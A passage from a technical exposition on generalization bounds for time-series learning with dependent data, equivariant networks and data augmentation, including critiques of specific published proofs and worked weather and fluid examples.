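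$$n\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) describes as a classical measure of the information lost to correlation. With $\lambda = 0.98$, 10,000 days are worth 101. The fraction of wet days in the record has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for independent days.

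The usual way to extend this to a whole class of models is blocking, which cuts the record into pieces long enough to be nearly independent and counts each piece as one example. Taking every 350th day gives 28 days. Each selected day is within 0.0004, in total variation distance, of being independent of the previous one, so treating all 28 as independent adds about 0.01 to the probability that the bound fails. Shorter gaps give more examples but increase this added probability. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) makes the choice of gap explicit in its bound, and *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes effective sample sizes directly from the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. In this example, blocking is pessimistic even for a simple average, since it counts 28 examples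 instead of 101.

Another route keeps all the data and changes McDiarmid's inequality. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2012) proves a version for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The concentration term in the earlier bound becomes

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

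where $\tau_{\min}$ is proportional to the mixing time. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is 0.04 for $\tau_{\min} = 1$ and 0.41 for $\tau_{\min} = 100$. Getting from 0.41 back to 0.04 takes a million examples. The constants are slightly worse than this suggests, because $\tau_{\min}$ is the mixing time to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplied by $\big(\frac{2-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\big)^2$, with the best choice of $\epsilon$. That factor is at least 4, so the term is 0.08 even for independent data.

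### Swapping examples: a tree of possible histories

In a time series, we can't swap $z_i$ and $z_i'$, because a different third day would have led to a different fourth. We instead draw each alternative example $Z_t'$ from the distribution of day $t$ given the observed days before it. Given that past, $Z_t$ and $Z_t'$ are interchangeable, but swapping them changes the history on which later days depend. The possible histories therefore form a binary tree, with two examples at each step, each with its own continuation.

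Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, build the complexity measure on such trees. A tree $\mathbf z$ of depth $T$ has an example at every node. The signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1}$ say whether to go right or left at each step, so they determine the example $\mathbf z_t(\sigma)$ at step $t$. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class of functions $g$ is

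$$\mathcal R_T^{\text{seq}} = \sup_{\mathbf z}\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_g\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t\,g\big(\mathbf z_t(\sigma)\big).$$

The random signs now select the next example as well as supplying the noise that the class is fitted to. If all the nodes at each level hold the same example, the definition reduces to ordinary Rademacher complexity on a fixed sample. Rakhlin and colleagues cite a theorem that for any process, stationary or not, the expected largest gap between the average conditional risk and the average observed loss is at most $2\mathcal R_T^{\text{seq}}$. A matching lower bound shows that no smaller bound holds for all processes.

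For a finite class of $N$ functions with values between $-1$ and 1, the complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\log N/T}$, just as for independent data. An infinite class can have much higher complexity on a tree than on fixed points. One example is the class of alarm rules that sound when the wind speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold. On three fixed speeds, these rules can produce only four of the eight possible patterns of alarms. A tree, however, can start at 0.5, move to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the sign, and then keep moving to the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each sign determines whether the threshold must lie above or below the current speed, and some threshold meets all these conditions. The rules can therefore match every pattern of signs, so the complexity is 0.5 at any depth, compared with an ordinary complexity of 0.075 on 100 distinct fixed speeds.

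Real wind speeds aren't chosen to defeat an alarm rule, so Kuznetsov and Mohri also use a version that averages over trees generated by the process itself. In their example, the process takes only the values 0 and 1, so the threshold rules amount to two distinct functions, whereas the worst-case count is at least $2^T$. They place forecasting between i.i.d. learning and prediction against an adversary.

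Their simpler bound uses the worst-case complexity, with the weights $q_t$ in place of $1/T$. For losses of at most $M$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Z_{T+1})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T] \le \sum_t q_t f(Z_t) + \mathrm{disc}(q) + 6M\sqrt{\pi\log T}\,\mathcal R_T^{\text{seq}} + \|q\|_2\Big(1 + M\sqrt{2\log\tfrac1\delta}\Big).$$

Here $\|q\|_2$ is $1/\sqrt T$ for equal weights and $1/\sqrt s$ if the weight is split equally over only $s$ steps. The mixing time doesn't appear because the proof compares each day with its expectation given the past, not with a long-run average. The bound can still be very loose. With $M = 1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the factor in front of the complexity is 32, compared with 2 in the i.i.d. bound.

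### Rotated copies of one record

Rotating a 10,000-day record by all four quarter-turns gives 40,000 maps, but they still contain the same 100 changes between wet and dry. The rotated maps for a given day are functions of the original, so they add no information about what the weather might have done instead. In the concentration step, augmentation replaces each day's loss with its orbit average. The sequence stays the same length, so the group size $|G|$ doesn't enter the effective sample size. Wang and colleagues describe the augmented set as $|G|$ times bigger, but the concentration terms in their forecasting bound depend on the number of independent series and the weights $q_t$.

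*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst case for dependent data as a record in which every observation appears $k$ times in a row, so that $n$ observations contain $n/k$ useful examples. Transformed copies resemble these repeats, but they also reduce the variation within each orbit.

Data augmentation can help if the slow part of the process is a rotation. Suppose the weather alternates between long westerly and southerly spells, and southerly maps are exactly quarter-turns of westerly ones. The loss averaged over rotations is then the same in both kinds of spell, so the slow alternation no longer affects the estimate. An equivariant network has the same advantage if the loss is unchanged by rotation. Neither method helps with wet and dry spells, because no rotation turns one into the other.

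### A bound for equivariant networks on Markov data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Equivariant Networks on Markov Data*, combine these ideas with the constraint on an equivariant network's weights. They build on Truong (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets*, who treated unconstrained networks. For classification, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they bound the error rate by

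$$\hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\ln(2D)\,\frac{R_W\,\|X\|_F}{n\gamma} + C_n + \sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right).$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is a training loss that also penalises correct answers whose score leads by less than a margin $\gamma$. $\|X\|_F$ measures the size of the inputs, $R_W$ measures the size of the weights, and $D$ is the number of weights in an equivariant layer that can be non-zero after a suitable change of coordinates. $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms.

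Equivariance reduces $R_W$ and $D$. For the layer with four temperatures in and four out, after the change of coordinates, $D$ is 6, compared with 16 for an unconstrained layer. The part of $R_W$ that measures the layer's weights also falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so $R_W\ln(2D)$ is about half its unconstrained value for the same weight matrix. The reduction is largest when each layer has many different symmetry modes and only one copy of each.

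$C_n$ covers the difference between the starting distribution and the long-run one:

$$C_n = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m} + \frac{64\,\chi}{m^2}}.$$

Here $m = n(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the factor by which one step shrinks the influence of the starting point, 0.98 in the wet and dry example. $\chi$ is the root-mean-square relative difference between the starting probabilities and the long-run ones, so it is 0 in equilibrium and 1 after a dry start. Li and colleagues present $C_n$ as the penalty for starting away from the long-run distribution, but it doesn't vanish when $\chi = 0$. With 10,000 days, $C_n$ is 0.100 if the record starts in equilibrium and 0.108 if the record starts in a dry spell. The actual difference between expected training loss and risk is zero in equilibrium and at most 0.0025 after a dry start.

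A more serious problem is that the proof assumes one can exchange single examples between two independent copies of a Markov chain, which is the step that required a tree. A chain with ten million states that stays where it is with probability 0.99 and otherwise jumps to a random state visits about 10,000 states in a million steps. A class that can label every state freely includes a model that is right on all the visited states and wrong on all the others, so its training error is zero and its risk is 0.999. Li and colleagues' theorem for general classes puts the risk below 0.2. The ordinary Rademacher complexity is only about 0.035, because the random signs change during each stay of about 100 steps and a model that gives each state one label cannot match them. A sound version would measure complexity at the effective sample size or over a tree. Equivariance would still shrink the class,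 so the comparison between constrained and unconstrained networks probably still holds, but the formula is not a reliable guarantee.

The experiments add little support. Li and colleagues generated points on a circle, either independently or as a Markov chain in which each point's angle differs slightly from the last, and gave every point a random label of 0 or 1. No classifier can beat 50% accuracy on new points with random labels, so the experiment measures only how well a network memorises. An ordinary network generalised worse on the Markov points than on the independent ones.

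Li and colleagues then trained a rotation-equivariant network on the Markov points. They write that this "leads to an increase in generalization error", which contradicts their theorem and their conclusion that equivariance helps. They may have meant "decrease". All points on a circle are rotations of one another, so an exactly invariant classifier gives them all the same answer and cannot memorise their labels. Its training error would be near 50%, and the gap between training and test error would be small because the network learned nothing. In further tests on higher-dimensional data and rotated handwritten digits, networks with fewer copies of each mode tended to generalise better, with some fluctuation. Having fewer copies also makes a network smaller, which could explain the trend without the theorem.

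### Learning with little mixing

Dependence does not always cost samples. Suppose the rainfall on a dry day averages 0, on a wet day 2, and each day adds independent noise with variance 1. One model predicts a separate average for wet and dry days, and another predicts a single number for all days. With 10,000 days, their excess risks relative to the best model of the same kind are:

| Model | Independent days | One continuous record |
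|---|---|---|
| Separate averages for wet and dry days | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| One average for all days | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |

The first model learns from about 5,000 wet days and 5,000 dry ones, and because the noise is independent from day to day, the long runs of wet days don't matter. The second model has to estimate how often it is wet, and for that the record provides only as much information as 101 independent days.

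Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove this for least squares with general function classes. The data follow $Y_t = f_\star(X_t) + W_t$, where the noise $W_t$ has mean zero given the past. The model class must contain $f_\star$, as the first rainfall model does. They also require that no model hides its errors in rare states. Formally, if $h$ is the difference between a model and $f_\star$, then the average of $\|h\|^4$ over the record must be at most $C$ times the average of $\|h\|^2$ raised to a power $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. Their bound on the excess risk is

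$$8\,\mathbb{E}M_T + r^2 + B^2 N_r\exp\left(-\frac{T\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\,\Gamma^2}\right).$$

$M_T$ measures how well the class can fit the noise, and its standard bound is the same as for independent data. $B$ limits the size of the errors, $N_r$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class at scale $r$, and $\Gamma$ measures dependence, from 1 for independent inputs up to the order of $T$ for inputs that never change. $\Gamma$ appears only inside the exponential, which becomes negligible once the record is long enough, provided that $\alpha > 1$ and $\Gamma^2$ grows slowly enough with $T$. Ziemann and Tu call the period before then the burn-in. The rainfall example also needs a burn-in, because 61% of 50-day records contain only one kind of spell.

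The proof avoids the concentration step, where slow mixing weakened the bound. It needs only a one-sided guarantee that a model far from $f_\star$ is also far from it on the observed series. Proving this is easier than proving that every training loss is close to its mean.

Ziemann and Tu tested the result on a simulated 25-dimensional system that forgets its past more slowly as $\rho$ approaches 1, using $\rho = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.99$. They compared training on one trajectory with training on independent states that had the same distribution at each time. The two excess risks got closer as the trajectory grew longer, but this took longer for $\rho = 0.99$. The guaranteed burn-in for this kind of system contains a factor of $(1-\rho)^{-6}$, so it is a million times longer for $\rho = 0.99$ than for $\rho = 0.9$, ignoring logarithms.

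Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues showing that, for linear regression, the loss of samples is unavoidable in the worst case unless the class is assumed to contain the truth. In their 2024 paper, Ziemann and colleagues drop this assumption for many classes, such as smooth functions and linear models with well-behaved inputs. They still use blocks, but they replace Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a block's total, with Bernstein's, which uses its variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total of $k$ errors has $k$ times the variance of one error, and blocking does not worsen the main term of the bound. If the errors are correlated, the variance is larger and the bound grows accordingly, as it must for the second rainfall model.

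For a symmetric model, the value of a long record therefore depends on how accurate the symmetry is. If the true dynamics are exactly equivariant and the network can represent them, the remaining errors can be fresh noise at each step, and after the burn-in a long record is nearly as informative as the same number of independent samples. If hills or coastlines break the symmetry, an exactly equivariant forecaster makes the same kind of error throughout a spell of similar weather, and this correlation over time makes its weights harder to estimate.

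## Bounds for augmentation and equivariance in forecasting

In a 2022 ICML workshop paper, Wang and colleagues compared data augmentation with equivariant networks for forecasting. They concluded that equivariant networks have a tighter generalisation bound than augmentation, and that approximately equivariant networks may outperform both when the symmetry is imperfect. Several of their proofs have gaps. A corrected version of the first conclusion holds under a condition on the best model, but the argument for the second fails.

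### The setting and the general bound

The data are $N$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps each, for example films of $N$ tanks of stirred fluid. Each tank evolves deterministically, but its starting state and properties such as viscosity vary at random from tank to tank. An example $Z_t^{(i)}$ pairs the $k$ frames before time $t$ in film $i$ with the frame at time $t$. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\Big(q_1L(\theta,Z_1^{(i)})+\dots+q_TL(\theta,Z_T^{(i)})\Big),$$

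where $L(\theta,Z)$ is the loss of the model with weights $\theta$, and $q_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The quantity to bound is $R_{T+1}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,Z_{T+1})$, the expected loss at the next step of a new tank. Kuznetsov and Mohri instead bounded the loss at the next step of the record already observed. The discrepancy changes accordingly, and becomes the largest gap over the models between $\sum_t q_t\,\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,Z_t)$ and $R_{T+1}(\theta)$.

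Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model, $\theta^*$ the best model in $\Theta$, and $M$ the largest possible loss. The general bound of Wang and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{T+1}(\hat\theta) - R_{T+1}(\theta^*) \le 2\,\mathrm{disc}(q) + 6M\sqrt{4\pi\log T}\;\mathcal R_T^{\text{seq}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \|q\|_2\Big(M\sqrt{8\log\tfrac1\delta}+1\Big).$$

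The discrepancy counts twice because drift can make the trained model look better on the past than it will be, and can make $\theta^*$ look worse. $\mathcal R_T^{\text{seq}}$ is the sequential Rademacher complexity from the previous section. The term with $N$ allows for chance in the training loss of $\theta^*$, and the term with $\|q\|_2$ allows for chance in the training loss of the whole class. With equal weights, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the values are:

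| Steps per trajectory | Factor on the complexity | Term with $\lVert q\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 0.06 |

The term with $N$ is 0.27 for 100 trajectories and 0.09 for 1,000. Even for a class of ten models and 10,000 steps, the standard limit on the complexity is 0.021, and multiplying it by 65 gives 1.4. The excess risk here cannot exceed 1, so the bound is very loose. Filming more tanks does not reduce the last term, which at 100 steps is 0.59 for both ten trajectories and a million.

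### More steps cannot replace more trajectories

The number of trajectories drops out because the proof replaces the average over $N$ trajectories with a single trajectory. This is a valid inequality, but it loses the benefit of averaging. The next step is invalid because it swaps single time steps between two independent trajectories, the same kind of swap that undermined the bound of Li and colleagues for Markov chains. For example, if one tank swirls clockwise and another anticlockwise, swapping frame 50 between their films produces two films that no tank could produce.

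The bound can fail for steady flows. Suppose each tank stays forever in one of ten million equally likely states, and a forecast has loss 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The model class can give any forecast for any state. With 1,000 tanks, one model is right on every training state and wrong on all the others, so it has zero training loss but a risk of at least 0.9999, while $\theta^*$ has zero risk. The discrepancy is zero because there is no drift. Each model's loss on these data is the same at every step, so the random signs nearly cancel and the complexity is only 0.004 for 10,000 steps. The bound then limits the excess risk to about 0.40, which is far below this model's actual excess risk.

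The remedy is to treat each whole trajectory as one example. Its loss is $\sum_t q_t L(\theta,Z_t^{(i)})$, and these losses are independent from one trajectory to the next. For losses between 0 and 1 and non-negative weights that sum to 1, the i.i.d. bound from the first section gives

$$R_{T+1}(\hat\theta) - R_{T+1}(\theta^*) \le 2\,\mathrm{disc}(q) + 2\mathcal R_N + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

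where $\mathcal R_N$ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity with one random sign per trajectory. In the example of the steady tanks, $2\mathcal R_N$ is at least 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The formula needs no assumption about mixing and no tree of histories, but it does need many trajectories. For a single record of one ocean, the last term is 2.7, and only a bound of the kind that Kuznetsov and Mohri proved can help.

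The corollaries that follow need only the general form of these bounds, which is a discrepancy, a complexity and a term for chance.

### The equivariant class is smaller

Wang and colleagues compare the complexity of the equivariant class with that of the augmented one in a lemma that has a two-line proof. Let $\bar L(\theta,z)$ be the orbit-averaged loss, and suppose that $G$ leaves the loss unchanged. An equivariant model has the same loss on every copy of an example, so $L(\theta,z) = \bar L(\theta,z)$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta_E$. Therefore

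$$\{L(\theta,\cdot):\theta\in\Theta_E\}\subseteq\{\bar L(\theta,\cdot):\theta\in\Theta\}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathcal R(L\circ\Theta_E)\le\mathcal R(\bar L\circ\Theta),$$

because a supremum over a smaller set cannot be larger. The argument works for ordinary and sequential complexity alike. The discrepancy is also a supremum over the class, so it too is no larger for equivariant models than for the orbit-averaged losses of all models.

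A smaller complexity need not mean a smaller risk. Suppose it never rains and the northward wind is always 1 or −1. One model predicts no rain, and the other predicts rainfall equal to the northward wind. Reversing the wind should not change the rainfall, so only the no-rain model is invariant. The equivariant class therefore contains a single loss function, which is always 0, and has zero complexity. The other model has a squared error of 1 on every map and every reversed copy, so the augmented class contains the constant loss functions 0 and 1. Its complexity on one series of 100 steps is about 0.04, and multiplying by the factor of 46 gives 1.8. Yet both methods choose the no-rain model and have zero risk.

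### The equivariant network and its approximation gap

For an equivariant network, Wang and colleagues use the complexity of $\Theta_E$ in the general bound and add the term

$$\|L\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathcal W(Z_{T+1}, gZ_{T+1}).$$

$\|L\|_{\text{Lip}}$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the example, and $\mathcal W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which Chen and colleagues also used to bound the bias from augmentation.

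The proof splits the excess risk over $\theta^*$ into six differences. One is at most zero if the trained network fits the data at least as well as $\theta^*$. The proof sets another to zero, which is correct if $\theta^*$ has the same loss on transformed copies as on the originals. Both steps are valid if the best model in all of $\Theta$ is equivariant, an assumption the paper does not state. But if $\theta^*$ is equivariant, the Wasserstein term is unnecessary, because the difference it bounds is also zero.

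If $\theta^*$ is not equivariant, we can apply the general bound to $\Theta_E$ alone and then add the approximation gap

$$a_E = \min_{\theta\in\Theta_E}R_{T+1}(\theta) - \min_{\theta\in\Theta}R_{T+1}(\theta).$$

The gap is positive if the task breaks the symmetry, as gravity breaks rotational symmetry for a rising plume. It can also be positive on a symmetric task if no symmetric choice of the network's weights performs well. In the earlier swap example, the network computed $e^{\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2}$. With both weights limited to between −1 and 1, the best invariant network has a loss of 0 and the best unconstrained one has a loss of −1.38, so $a_E = 1.38$.

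The Wasserstein term is an upper bound on $a_E$ if the loss is convex and $\Theta_E$ contains the output-averaged version of $\theta^*$. The averaged model's loss is then at most the average loss of $\theta^*$ over transformed copies, which exceeds the loss of $\theta^*$ on the originals by at most the Wasserstein term. The published formula therefore holds under these two extra conditions, provided it is derived from a valid general bound.

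The bound can be far above the true gap. Suppose the wind at one station is a constant westerly of 5 metres per second, and each example pairs one reading with the next. A quarter-turn moves an example a distance of 10 and a half-turn moves it 14.1, so the average over the four rotations is 8.5. If the loss changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the term is 0.85. But the rule "the next reading equals this one" is equivariant and always right, so $a_E$ is zero.

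### The augmented model and its mismatched losses

For the augmented model $\hat\theta_G$, Wang and colleagues use the complexity of the orbit-averaged losses. They add the same Wasserstein term at time $T+1$ and a similar one for the training steps.

This proof also relies on the trained model fitting the original data at least as well as $\theta^*$. Augmentation does not guarantee that, because it minimises the averaged loss, which may worsen the fit to the originals. Another step uses a distance between distributions to limit the difference between two averages over the recorded data. This step can fail, because a short record may contain mostly westerlies even if all four wind directions are equally likely, and its rotated copies will then differ from it. The stated bound multiplies the distance at the training steps by $q_t$, but the proof gives a limit without that factor. With 100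 equally weighted steps, the factor makes the term a hundred times smaller.

A cleaner route makes the comparison at test time. Let $\bar R_{T+1}(\theta)$ be the averaged loss at step $T+1$. Then

$$R_{T+1}(\hat\theta_G)-R_{T+1}(\theta^*) = \big[R_{T+1}(\hat\theta_G)-\bar R_{T+1}(\hat\theta_G)\big] + \big[\bar R_{T+1}(\hat\theta_G)-\bar R_{T+1}(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\bar R_{T+1}(\theta^*)-R_{T+1}(\theta^*)\big].$$

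The general bound applies to the middle bracket because $\hat\theta_G$ minimises the averaged training loss. The outer brackets arise because training uses the averaged loss and testing uses the plain one. Each is at most the Wasserstein term at time $T+1$, so the bound includes that term twice and has no separate term for the training steps.

The two bounds now line up:

| Part of the bound | Equivariant network | Augmented model |
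|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Over equivariant models | Over averaged losses of all models, at least as large |
| Complexity | Of the equivariant class | Of the averaged losses, at least as large |
| Extra term | Approximation gap $a_E$ | Mismatch of losses, at most two Wasserstein terms |

If the best model is equivariant, then $a_E = 0$ and the equivariant bound is at least as tight in every row. This is a sound version of what Wang and colleagues set out to show. If the best model is not equivariant, the equivariant bound can be looser. In the swap example, the data already contain every swapped copy, so the mismatch is zero while $a_E$ is 1.38.

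The mismatch matters most when tomorrow's data all have one orientation. The first bracket of the mismatch is then the loss in that orientation minus the average loss over all orientations. For a group of $|G|$ transformations and a non-negative loss, this difference can reach $|G|-1$ times the average.

### Approximately equivariant networks

Wang and colleagues define an approximately equivariant network as one whose worst-case equivariance error is at most $\varepsilon$. Their bound for such networks adds the Wasserstein term and $2\xi$, where $\xi$ bounds the training loss of $\theta^*$, and subtracts the trained network's worst-case equivariance error times $\|q\|_1$, which is 1 when the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They take the negative term to suggest that networks that break the symmetry by the right amount tend to generalise better.

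The negative term comes from a correct observation. If $\theta^*$ fits the original data well but is not equivariant, it must fit the transformed copies badly. By the triangle inequality, its averaged training loss exceeds its plain training loss by at least

$$(\text{average equivariance error of }\theta^*) - 2\xi.$$

The proof then replaces this average over the data with the worst case, which is larger, so the bound subtracts too much. Suppose the true wind follows the symmetry on 99 maps out of 100 and departs from it by 0.5 on the other, where a storm hits a ridge. The average error is at most 0.005, but the bound subtracts 0.5. The replacement would be roughly right only if the equivariance error were similar on every map. Even then, the average would be at most three-quarters of the worst case, because one of the four rotations is the identity and has zero error.

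Using the average instead removes the advantage. The Wasserstein term must be at least the amount by which the averaged loss of $\theta^*$ at test time exceeds its plain loss. By the same triangle inequality, if the test data resemble the training data, the Wasserstein term plus $2\xi$ is at least as large as the average equivariance error, which offsets what the bound subtracts. Applying the general bound directly to the approximately equivariant class does at least as well.

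There is a trade-off between complexity and approximation gap. The approximately equivariant class contains the equivariant class and lies inside the unconstrained one, so its complexity and approximation gap both lie between theirs. The gap is zero if $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the class to contain $\theta^*$.

The linear layer with four temperatures in and four out shows how much this can help. Its true matrix was an equivariant one, with 4 free weights, plus a deviation of squared size $\varepsilon^2 = 0.1$ in the other 12 directions. Instead of fitting the deviation freely or forcing it to zero, we can fit it and keep only a fraction $c$ of the estimate, much as a penalty on asymmetry would. The risk from those 12 directions is then $c^2v + (1-c)^2\varepsilon^2$, where $v = 12\sigma^2/n$. The best choice of $c$ brings it down to

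$$\frac{v\,\varepsilon^2}{v+\varepsilon^2},$$

which is smaller than both $v$, the risk of fitting freely, and $\varepsilon^2$, the risk of exact symmetry. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, and counting the $4/n$ from the equivariant weights, the total risks are:

| Examples | No symmetry | Exact symmetry | Approximate symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| 120 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.083 |
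| 240 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.050 |

Approximate symmetry performs best in every row, whereas imposing only the half-turns never did. These figures assume independent examples and the best value of $c$, which one has to estimate in practice.

In Petrache and Trivedi's i.i.d. bound, by contrast, breaking the symmetry adds $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest change in a model's loss under a transformation. Each model's risk and training loss are both within $\varepsilon$ of their averaged versions, so switching to averaged losses adds $\varepsilon$ twice. Only a smaller approximation error can offset this increase, and they bound that error by $(C-\varepsilon)^2$ when every model respects the whole group to within $\varepsilon \le C$.

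The sum $2\varepsilon + (C-\varepsilon)^2$ falls as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero only if $C$ is greater than 1. In the paper's illustration $C = 0.04$, so the sum, taken at face value, is smallest with exact symmetry. This is too pessimistic about relaxing the symmetry, because some freedom always helped in the linear layer. The $2\varepsilon$ is a worst-case term that more data cannot reduce, even though a model given more data can fit its deviation from symmetry accurately.

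### Drift along the orbit

The discrepancy is where symmetry can help most with temporal drift. Suppose the distribution at each time is a transformed version of one fixed distribution, so that $Z_t$ has the same distribution as $h_tZ_0$ for some $h_t$ in $G$. If $G$ leaves the loss unchanged, then for every equivariant model

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,Z_t) = \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,h_tZ_0) = \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta,Z_0).$$

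The risk is the same at all times, so the discrepancy over equivariant models is zero for any weights that sum to 1.

For example, an ocean current might flow at 1 metre per second and turn by one degree a day. Training covers 90 days, from one degree north of east to due north, and the test is day 91. One unconstrained model always forecasts an eastward current. Its loss, measured as the length of the error, averages 0.754 over the 90 days and reaches 1.427 on day 91, so the discrepancy over unconstrained models is at least 0.67. A model that is equivariant to all rotations can only stretch the current and turn it by a fixed angle, so its loss is the same every day. The equivariant model that turns the current by one degree forecasts every day correctly.

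Zero discrepancy does not guarantee a good model. If $G$ also contains reflections, an equivariant forecaster whose only input is today's current must treat the left and right of that current alike, so its forecast must lie along the current's own line. Its error is at least 0.017 every day.

Kuznetsov and Mohri's walker on a ring is an example of this argument. From the current position $x$, each model predicts $a(x-1)+b(x+1)$ with $a+b=1$, and they note that the discrepancy can be positive without this restriction. The restriction is equivalent to shift equivariance, because moving the walker by $c$ places moves the forecast by $(a+b)c$, which equals $c$ only if $a+b=1$ (ignoring the point where the numbering starts again). Without it, the class includes the model $a=b=0$, which always predicts position 0. That model's error is about 10 when the walker is near position 10 and about 500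 near position 500, so it depends on where the walker has drifted.

Augmentation gives part of the same benefit. The averaged loss of any model is also constant along an orbit, so the discrepancy over averaged losses is zero. But the day 91 test uses only one direction, so the mismatch between averaged and plain loss remains. An augmented model that forecasts well on average over all directions may still do badly at 91 degrees.

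Symmetry does not reduce the discrepancy if the drift leaves the orbit. Suppose a stirred fluid always starts a step at 1 metre per second, in some direction, and has always lost 10% of its speed by the end. Overnight the fluid thickens, so tomorrow it will lose 30%. A model that forecasts $f(v)$ from the starting velocity $v$ then has its loss change from $\|f(v)-0.9v\|$ to $\|f(v)-0.7v\|$. By the triangle inequality, this change is at most 0.2 for every model. The equivariant model $f(v)=0.9v$ reaches this limit, since its loss rises from 0 to 0.2. The discrepancy is therefore 0.2 whether or not the models are required to be equivariant.

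If a current both turns and thickens, only the thickening contributes to the discrepancy over equivariant models. An equivariant model's risk depends only on the data distribution averaged over the group, and turning the current doesn't change that average.

The argument extends to forecasts many steps ahead, in which the model takes its own output as the next input. A chain of equivariant steps is equivariant, so the risk stays the same along the orbit at every horizon. In Wang's simulated worlds, the equivariant model's equivariance error was at most $2\times10^{-7}$ at every horizon he tried, while the unconstrained model's equivariance error grew with each extra step.

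### Lower bounds and later theory

Wang and colleagues point out that they compare only upper bounds, "which can be arbitrarily loose in practice". To improve the comparison, they propose deriving sharper bounds with PAC-Bayesian analysis and proving lower bounds on the error of each method.

In *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, Behboodi and Cesa (2022) derive a bound that depends on the size of the group and on which symmetry modes each layer uses. They find in theory and in experiments that larger groups generally improve generalisation. The bound does not cover forecasting, and an upper bound for equivariant networks cannot show that augmentation does worse. Li and colleagues study dependent data, but they compare equivariant networks with unconstrained ones and leave out augmentation. They also assume that the process settles into a fixed long-run distribution,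 which rules out lasting drift.

A lower bound for independent examples separates the two methods. In the earlier classification example from Shao and colleagues, each classifier labels ten of the numbers from 1 to 20 as 1 and everything else, including negative numbers, as 0. The data contain only the ten numbers from 1 to 20 that the true classifier labels 0.

Now suppose the class also contains a classifier that labels everything as 0. It is the only one in the class unchanged by a flip of sign, so an equivariant learner must choose it and makes no mistakes, even without data. With augmentation, after four of the ten natural inputs have been seen, 8,008 other classifiers still fit every example and its flipped copy. A learner that picks at random among the classifiers that fit will almost certainly pick one of these and make the same 3.75 mistakes on average as before.

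Shao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any class containing classifiers of this kind, which label $d$ out of $2d$ numbers 1, some augmented learner needs on the order of $d/\epsilon$ examples to reach an error of $\epsilon$. This isn't true of every augmented learner, since one that picks the simplest classifier would find the right one at once. The augmentation objective alone therefore does not guarantee the benefit of equivariance. The result leaves open how gradient descent on a neural network selects among the models that fit.

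In *Adaptive Symmetry Discovery for Dynamical System Identification*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) study systems of the form $x_{t+1} = W\Phi(x_t)$, where $\Phi$ is a known list of features and $W$ is an unknown matrix. For systems with a known finite symmetry group, they derive the exact minimum length of a single noiseless trajectory that determines $W$, for almost every system and starting state. Because this length is exact, the comparison with the unconstrained case does not rest on upper bounds. They also show how to achieve the same length when the group is unknown but belongs to a known family.

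Suppose tomorrow's temperatures at the four weather stations are a fixed matrix times today's. Each row of the matrix has four unknown weights, and each transition from one day to the next gives one equation per row, so an unconstrained learner needs four transitions. With the quarter-turn symmetry, the whole matrix has only four unknown weights, and each transition gives four equations, so one transition is enough. If the sun also adds the same unknown amount of heat at every station, the learner needs five transitions without the symmetry and two with it.

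Augmentation does equally well. Rotating one observed transition gives four transitions, and for almost every starting map these are enough to solve for all 16 unconstrained weights. With the extra heat, two observed transitions and their rotated copies are again enough. As in linear regression, the symmetry saves data whichever method supplies it. Any gap between the methods in this setting would have to come from noise, partial augmentation, or models that are not linear in their weights.

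## Forecasting experiments with fluids, oceans and robot pushing

In the noiseless linear system, augmentation and built-in symmetry needed the same amount of data. Fluid forecasting uses nonlinear networks, and augmentation usually includes only some of the possible transformed copies, so the two methods can differ. The best-known tests come from Rui Wang, Robin Walters and Rose Yu, whose 2020 paper also supplied the rule for rotating a wind map.

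### Symmetries of a moving fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids, keep their form under several changes to a velocity field $w(x,t)$. Besides rotation, Wang and colleagues used three:

- Uniform motion adds a constant velocity $c$ to every arrow, as if we watched the fluid from a moving train.
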